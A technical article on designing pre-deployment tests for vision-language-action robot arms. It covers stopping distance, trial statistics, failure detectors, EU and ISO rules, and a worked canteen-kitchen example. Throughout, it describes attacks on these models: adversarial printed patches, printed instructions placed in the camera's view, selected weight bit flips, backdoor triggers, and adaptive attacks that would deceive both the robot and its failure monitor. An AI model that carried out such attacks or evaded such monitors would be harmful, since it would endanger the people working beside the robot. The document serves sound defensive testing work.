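Harm also depends on how hard and how fast the robot moves. Li and colleagues note that the industrial standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 set requirements for limiting force, monitoring speed and stopping safely. A success rate doesn't show whether a robot meets these requirements.

The energy of a moving arm is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where $m$ is its effective mass and $v$ its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Peak speed near a person is therefore more useful than average speed over the whole run. A slow arm can also injure someone by pressing a hand against a table, so the test should record the peak force and how long it lasts.

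If the brakes act after a delay $t_r$ and then slow the arm at a constant rate $b$, the stopping time and distance are

$$t_{\text{stop}} = t_r + \frac{v}{b}, \qquad d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second starts braking after a 0.1-second delay and decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. It takes 0.3 seconds and 20 centimetres to stop. At half the speed, it stops in 7.5 centimetres.

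Some effects continue after the attack ends. Li and colleagues call this persistence a critical metric that is often overlooked. It can be measured as

$$t_{\text{persist}} = t_{\text{recovered}} - t_{\text{attack ends}}$$

where recovery means that the commands have returned to the range seen in clean runs. After someone removes a patch, the robot may still finish the current action chunk. A malicious instruction remains active until someone replaces it, and altered weights remain until someone reloads the model. The commands can also recover when the damage can't be undone, for instance after the robot has dropped a glass. A test should therefore record the state of the scene as well as the recovery time.

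### Averages and worst cases

A model can have a moderate average failure rate and still fail one task nearly every time. With a random patch in view, OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial averaged 28.8% in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the standard deviation across the ten tasks was 24.2 percentage points, so the model must have failed some tasks much more often than average.

A worst-case score takes the lowest success rate among the tested conditions. The true worst case may be lower, but the score can also be too pessimistic when each condition has few trials. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 90% in each of 50 conditions, and the tester runs ten trials per condition. There is a 97% chance that at least one condition will show seven successes or fewer. Repeating the worst conditions with new trials separates real weaknesses from bad luck.

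Random tests are especially poor at finding rare weaknesses. OpenVLA has about 7 billion weights, which take up 56 billion bits in INT8 format. If a million of those bits could each stop the robot when flipped, 300 random flips would have only about a 0.5% chance of hitting at least one. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such a bit, and on LIBERO-Long a single selected flip was enough.

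### Failure detectors

A monitor that stops the robot when a run starts to go wrong could reduce harm without fixing the model. Most such detectors calculate a failure score at each step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present a detector called VLA-TUG and evaluate it with two rates:

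$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{the run succeeds})$$

$$\text{early-detection rate} = P(t_{\text{alarm}} \le t_{\text{fail}} \mid \text{the run fails})$$

The share of failures that the detector misses or catches too late is one minus the early-detection rate.

Many failure detectors guarantee a limit on either false alarms or missed failures, but not both. *SAFE* (2025) sets its threshold using successful runs, which limits the false-alarm rate but not the number of missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet this guarantee.

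Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both rates together, and their method gives no threshold if the data can't support those limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. When the method did give a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases, because the statistical guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

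The detector's overall score was its early-detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20%. With π0.5, VLA-TUG scored 75.1% on familiar LIBERO tasks and 47.9% on new ones. On new tasks with a real robot, it scored 25.8%, not far above chance.

An alarm's meaning also depends on how often the robot fails. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $D$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

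$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose $D$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%. If the robot fails 40% of the time, 84% of alarms are real, but if it fails 1% of the time, only about 7% are. In 1,000 tasks at that lower failure rate, the detector would raise 8 real alarms and 99 false ones, and operators might start to ignore them. A detector tested on an unreliable laboratory robot can therefore look much more useful than it would be on a reliable commercial one.

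The early-detection rate counts an alarm that arrives at the moment of failure, when it may be too late to act. A stricter measure counts only alarms that leave enough time to stop:

$$\text{useful-detection rate} = P(t_{\text{fail}} - t_{\text{alarm}} \ge t_{\text{stop}} \mid \text{the run fails})$$

In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated tests, the model produced a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, and the detector updated its score each time. An arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop would therefore need the alarm at least one update before the failure. An AI model reviewed the videos and set the failure time as the moment a mistake became apparent, but for safety, the time of contact with a person matters more.

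*FailureSpot* (2026) compares the average alarm time with the average time failures begin. These averages can match even if half the alarms come too late. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. One reliably catches many failures, including dangerous behaviour, and the other reacts earlier because it doesn't depend on erratic movement. If each signal alone caused false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the combination would cause them in 5% to 10%.

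A detector that looks only for erratic movement would probably miss a frozen arm. *FreezeVLA* suggests that people and monitoring software could mistake a frozen robot for one on standby, though its experiments didn't test this. Podolinsky and colleagues tested ordinary failures, such as missed grasps, but not adaptive attacks, which would have to deceive both the robot and the detector.

### Matching the test to the architecture

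The table pairs each design feature with a suitable test. The control is a harmless change of similar size, and the last column lists what the test could still miss.

| Architectural feature | Test | Primary metric | Matched control | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instructions enter one backbone | Printed order in the scene | Share of runs that follow the print | Same sign with meaningless letters | A model that ignores all words will pass |
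| Visual encoder shared with public models | Patches made on the target and on related models | Retained success | Random patch in the same positions | Patterns that nobody tried |
| Token or regression head | Patch that forces a chosen command | Share of steps with that command | Random patch of the same size | Whether the command is dangerous in that scene |
| Flow-matching head | Patch aimed at early denoising steps | Retained success at several pixel limits | Random patch with the same starting noise | A sharp threshold above the highest limit tested |
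| Action chunks | Obstacle that enters just after an image | Safety violation rate | Same obstacle moving outside the arm's path | Delays missing from a simulator that pauses for the model |
| Delta commands | Small error in a constant direction | Final position error | Errors of the same size that alternate in direction | Drift that appears only in longer tasks |
| Proprioception | Chosen false readings, sent to the model and then also to the controller | Safety violation rate | Random noise of the same size | A rare pose that triggers a backdoor |
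| Written reasoning | Swapped object names in the reasoning | Share of runs that complete the wrong task | Paraphrase with the same meaning | Attacks that change only the movement |
| Training on outside data | Unusual objects, words and poses, alone and combined | Loss of success with each possible trigger | Same trigger shown to a model trained on trusted data | Triggers missing from the list |
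| Weights stored in memory | Selected bit flips | Success at several attack budgets | Random flips of the same bit positions in the same layers | A better search that needs fewer flips |
| No check on meaning after the action head | Scenes where a smooth, slow movement causes harm | Safety violation rate | Same movement with a harmless object | Hazards for which nobody wrote a rule |

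## How to design the tests before deployment

Suppose a company canteen plans to install a robot arm beside its cooks to stack bowls, load the dishwasher and move pans off the hob. The arm's supplier took a public flow-matching model, fine-tuned it on demonstrations from similar kitchens and compressed the weights to INT8. The robot uses one camera above the worktop and another on its wrist. A separate filter slows the arm when someone comes close.

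The test team first lists the hazards and who could cause them, then freezes the system under test, measures its success rate under normal conditions, adds everyday disturbances, attacks the robot, confirms the results on the real arm, and retests after updates. The tests that take less work come early so that the team doesn't spend time attacking a model that can't stack bowls under normal conditions.

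### Hazards and access

Test design can start with the risk assessment described in Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex). The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine's use, including foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury. For a VLA robot, the team should also record who could cause each hazard on purpose and what access they would need.

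| Hazard | Everyday cause | Deliberate cause | What the test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand pinned against the worktop | A cook reaches in while the arm finishes a chunk | A customer leaves a printed surface in the camera's view | Peak force and how long it lasts |
| A hot pan tipped over someone | The controller runs slowly | A technician changes the controller's settings | Tilt of the pan and distance to the person |
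| Cleaning fluid poured into food | Grease on the lens | Someone swaps labels or gives a false spoken order | Which container the arm picks up |
| A hand trapped after a stop | The filter raises a false alarm | Someone covers a camera | Time until a colleague can free the hand |

Customers at the serving hatch can put something in front of the camera without a login, so attacks through what the camera sees deserve the most testing. The team would learn little from testing the model against an intruder with full control of the robot's computer, because protection against that intruder has to come from computer security and from force limits that software can't change.

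### The exact system under test

A test result applies to one combination of weights, compression, cameras, controller and filter. The team should record a cryptographic hash of the weight file, the number format, the control rate, the number of commands the arm executes per chunk, the camera positions and the version of every program.

This detail matters because the label "π0, 4-bit" could describe two compressed models that perform very differently. When Gao and colleagues stored π0's weights in four bits, the model kept its clean performance if small groups of weights each had their own scale, but clean success was only 10% if a whole output channel shared one scale.

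Published scores can also come from different weights than the ones released. Sawada and Kasahara measured a clean success rate of 76.4% for SmolVLA's public LIBERO checkpoint. The published rate was 87.3%, and the two differ because SmolVLA's developers had trained the public version on one eighth as many samples.

The camera mounts need marking too, because a cook wiping the scene camera could easily turn it more than 2 degrees. When Cui and colleagues changed the robot's hardware at five levels of severity, average success stayed within 5% of normal only at the mildest level, which for the scene camera meant a 2-degree turn.

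### How many trials

If all $n$ independent trials succeed, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

When an arm succeeds in all $n$ trials, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is the rate at which $n$ successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 20 trials this limit is 16.8%, so an arm with a perfect record could still fail about one task in six.

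A safety claim needs only an upper limit, so a one-sided test makes sense. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, that takes about ten hours. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials. The team has to choose the plan before it starts, because extending the test whenever a failure occurs would make the stated confidence wrong.

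### Paired starts and repeated seeds

The everyday disturbances should be ones that occur in the kitchen, such as steam, grease on the lens, low sun through the window, a sleeve in front of the camera, and the extractor fan drowning out an instruction. Testers can use physical measurements to set their strength. Sawada and Kasahara, for instance, scaled their command errors to produce about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres of tracking error.

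Each disturbed task must also remain possible to complete. Cui and colleagues checked that each condition had been solved by a controller that knew about the fault or by at least one of the tested models. After trying the disturbances one at a time, the testing team should combine them, because separate tests miss some failures.

Every disturbed run should have an undisturbed partner with the same starting positions. Suppose the arm succeeds in 36 of 40 clean trials and 30 of 40 with steam. If the two sets of trials used unrelated starts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. If they used the same 40 starts, and steam ruined six attempts and rescued none, the probability is

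$$2 \times 0.5^{6} \approx 3\%$$

because without a real effect each changed outcome would be equally likely to go either way. The 34 starts with unchanged outcomes drop out of the calculation.

Because flow-matching models sample their actions randomly, one run per start isn't enough. In Sawada and Kasahara's first run, the share of cases in which π0.5 survived six combined disturbances at the middle strength was 7 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.5 to 13.5) than the share that survived each disturbance separately. When they repeated the test with a new seed, the gap was only 3 points. The canteen's team should therefore run each start with several seeds and use the same seeds with and without the disturbance. Trials on the real arm need repeats as well, because a fixed seed doesn't control friction or the exact position of a bowl.

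### Why 300 trials may count as 77

Because outcomes cluster by task, as they did in LIBERO-RIG, repeats add less information than their number suggests. If a test has $n$ trials, $m$ of them per task, and outcomes within a task have correlation $\rho$, the trials carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials spread over ten tasks are worth about 77, and a perfect record shows only that the failure rate is below 3.8%. The same 300 trials spread over 100 tasks are worth 250 and bring the limit down to 1.2%. New tasks, objects and layouts therefore help more than extra repeats.

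Sawada and Kasahara avoided estimating the correlation by drawing whole tasks at random, with all their trials, 4,000 times and recalculating the result each time. This method doesn't work when the arm never fails, because every redraw then has zero failures. In that case, the team would have to take the correlation from earlier tests.

### Many comparisons

If a team runs 20 independent tests of harmless disturbances and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it when they tried their attack on π0 in five search directions. The effect of the weakest direction was significant on its own (p = 0.031) but not after the correction (p = 0.154), even though it more than halved the model's successes.

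That example also shows that the correction can make the team miss a real weakness, which in safety work may be worse than investigating a false one. The team can run new trials on every weakness flagged without the correction, and apply the correction only to the claims it publishes.

If the arm must pass every condition to be accepted, no correction for multiple tests is necessary. When each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an arm that is over the limit, an arm that is over the limit in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Allowing retries raises that chance. An arm exactly at the limit that gets five attempts at a test has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

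### Attacks rebuilt for each defence

All these intervals describe only the conditions that the team sampled, so they do not bound the success rate of an attacker who chooses the conditions, no matter how many tests with random patterns the arm has passed.

The attack stage is therefore a search, and it has to be run with the defences in place. A defence can make an old attack fail simply by changing the input the attack was designed for. Tae and Lee's DRIFT patch, for instance, recovered part of its effect once they rebuilt it to survive image compression. The canteen's team should tell the attacker about the filter, the image processing and any failure detector, and rebuild the attack whenever any of these changes.

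An attack may also fail because it was badly designed. Gao and colleagues tried a natural-looking objective that rewarded any departure from π0's normal action. After 1,000 bit flips, the model still completed 76.7% of its tasks, no worse than with intact weights. The objective has zero slope at the starting point, so the search had no direction to follow. With a better objective, about 100 flips stopped the robot, so a team that had tried only the first objective would have wrongly concluded that π0 was safe.

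Before treating a failed attack as evidence that a defense works, the team should confirm that the same method defeats the undefended model and gets stronger with a larger attack budget. The team should also try several objectives and starting points, then measure the strongest attack again on new starting points, because choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates its effect. For a kitchen robot, the attack's objective should be contact with a person or a tipped pan. An attack designed only to make the arm drop bowls may miss the slow, smooth movements that a speed limit would not stop.

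### With and without the safety filter

The filter protects the cooks, but it can also hide a worsening model. The chance of harm in a task is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{unsafe command}) \times P(\text{filter misses it} \mid \text{unsafe command})$$

If the model gives an unsafe command in 4% of tasks and the filter misses one in 100 of those commands, harm occurs in 0.04% of tasks. An update that raises the share of tasks with unsafe commands to 20% would raise the rate of harm to 0.2%, but a test of 300 tasks with the filter on would still have a 55% chance of showing no harm. With the filter off, the team would expect about 60 tasks with unsafe commands, up from 12 before the update. Trials with the filter off should take place in simulation, or on the real arm with low force and a dummy hand.

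Trials with the filter on are just as necessary, because the filter changes where the arm goes and what the cameras see next. The filter also takes time to run. Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure can delay a correct decision until the decision comes too late to help, so the team should measure stopping distance with every program running. If the model and the filter share a camera that is greasy or under attack, the filter may miss far more than one command in 100 when the model is wrong.

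### Records that behavioural tests can't replace

Since behavioural tests can't cover every backdoor trigger, the team also needs provenance records of who published the base checkpoint, who recorded and labelled each demonstration, and who ran the fine-tuning, along with a signed hash of the files at every handover. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the team can use these records to identify which robots run models trained on that contractor's data.

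The canteen needs integrity checks as well as provenance checks and behavioural tests, because provenance can't reveal later changes, such as an intruder altering the weights. The arm's computer should refuse to load unsigned weights at start-up and use memory that detects flipped bits while the model runs.

### On the real arm and after every update

The hardware trials should include the worst conditions from simulation and a random sample of the others, because simulators can miss safety violations. The team should run the trials in random order, and whoever judges the videos should not know which condition each one shows. In a patch test, the control print should look similar to the adversarial patch, or the judge will recognise the attack. A single unsafe contact proves that a hazard exists, but the team needs hundreds of trials to show that it is rare.

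Updates don't all require the full sequence.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights or fine-tuning | All of them, with rebuilt attacks |
| New compression or software for running the model | Clean trials, a sample of disturbances, timing, and attacks on images and weights |
| Camera moved or replaced | Clean trials, visual disturbances and printed attacks |
| New control rate or chunk length | Clean trials, delays, moving obstacles and stopping distance |
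| New filter or filter sensor | Every test with the filter on, with rebuilt attacks |
| New task or kitchen layout | The hazard list, then every test it affects |

The old and new versions should run from the same starting conditions. The team should set a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and show that the new version is worse by less than that. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test will rarely detect a real one. If 10% of starts change outcome between versions and the changes cancel exactly, the test takes about 110 pairs of runs. A real test needs more, because the changes rarely cancel exactly. If a supplier hosts the model in the cloud, the contract should require notice before any version change.

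### Setting the acceptance threshold

The threshold should depend on the type of harm. The canteen can decide how many broken bowls it will tolerate. For harm to people, it can start from the number of tasks the arm performs, which is 75,000 a year at 300 tasks a day, 250 days a year. If the most anyone will accept is one painful knock a year, the team would need about 225,000 harmless trials to show that the arm meets the limit, which would take about ten months of continuous testing.

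The team can make the problem manageable by testing the model and the filter separately. It can use 299 trials to show that the model gives unsafe commands in fewer than 1% of tasks, then automatically feed the filter 2,995 unsafe commands to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If neither test produces a failure, the results together support a rate of harm below 1 in 100,000 tasks with at least 90% confidence. This works only if the artificial commands resemble the model's real mistakes. The arm needs limits on force and reach that hold whatever the model does to prevent injuries that nobody would accept even once.

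Attacks need a different kind of threshold because their success rate depends on who searches for them. A usable rule is that, after a stated amount of searching, people who know the defences must have found no attack within a stated budget that causes unsafe contact while the filter is on. The canteen could accept attacks that only stop the arm, if stopping is safe.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation has manufacturers set the limits of safety functions in their own risk assessments. But a manufacturer gains from a lenient threshold, so the canteen and the cooks' safety representatives should agree to the threshold in writing before anyone sees the results, and an outside assessor should check the tests. The cooks don't need to understand neural networks to do this, because the threshold concerns how often something hits them and how hard. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean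 Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that workers need to know that someone has tested such systems properly and can trace their failures.

### Are white-box tests realistic?

A white-box attack can represent a real threat to the canteen's arm even if the supplier objects that outsiders don't have its weights, because the base model is public. Fine-tuning usually changes the visual encoder very little, so an attacker may already have a close copy of the part that processes the camera image. Patches made on OpenVLA or the model it was built on seriously disrupted related models.

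The objection is partly right. A DRIFT patch made on π0 barely affected π0.5, so a white-box failure shows that a weakness exists but not that an outsider would succeed in exploiting it. Still, finding the weakness this way usually takes less effort than a black-box search, and the canteen has only three months for testing. Attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as the arm is in service, and someone may copy the weights from its computer.

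Testers should run both white-box and transfer attacks and report the results separately. If a robot arm fails only when the attacker has the fine-tuned weights, its safety depends on keeping those weights secret, and the supplier must protect them accordingly. Customers of closed models can't run white-box tests themselves, so they should ask the supplier to share its results or give an outside tester access.

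The objection is strongest for bit flips. Gao and colleagues assume that an untrusted program shares the model's memory, and they don't claim that an attacker could physically deliver 100 to 300 chosen flips. A canteen whose robot computer runs no other programs can reasonably prioritize error-correcting memory over an elaborate bit-flip test.

### What standards and law require in December 2026

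ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers speed and separation monitoring, limits on power and force, and procedures for validating them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation. According to The Robot Report, the revision also absorbed the rules for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066 and added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects robot safety. The standard's published scope does not mention learned policies or adversarial testing.

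The standard may not apply to the canteen. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) limits Part 1 to industrial environments and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A closed staff kitchen is a borderline case, and an arm that serves customers at the hatch probably falls outside its scope. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* says the safety principles can still guide the design of other robots.

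The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document from August 2026 confirms. Industry groups had asked in a *Joint industry position* to delay the regulation's cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027.

Annex III comes closest to requiring adversarial tests, though it prescribes none and sets no success rate. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. A printed patch in a canteen arguably fits that description, since researchers have published the method. The annex also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and machines to collect evidence of changes to their software.

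According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), interprets this as covering any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. A person detector trained with machine learning in the canteen's filter might therefore need outside assessment, while a VLA model with fixed weights that only moves bowls might not, even though it controls where the arm goes.

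A planned European standard, EN 50742, will explain how to meet the corruption requirements. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that the final draft was out for a vote. Manufacturers would identify critical parts, analyse the threats and choose one of four security levels, with measures such as signed software and protected messages. These measures would help against altered weights and false commands but wouldn't stop a printed patch, because the patch changes no files or messages.

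The Digital Omnibus on AI (official text on EUR-Lex) removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect provisions including Article 15 of the AI Act, which lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate.

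Social Europe calls the wait a two-year limbo for workers, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general safety requirements still apply in full and that manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to take account of the current state of science and technology to avoid liability. Under that advice, a supplier who ignored published attacks on its base model would be taking a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

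The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products in general. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* gives December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance. The act should push suppliers to fix flaws like those in Unitree's robots, but it prescribes no test for a learned robot policy.

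People who use a robot arm at home may have less protection than cooks who use the same arm at work. ISO 10218 excludes household products, and the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, according to iTeh's summary. Whether a general-purpose robot arm counts as a household appliance is an open question.
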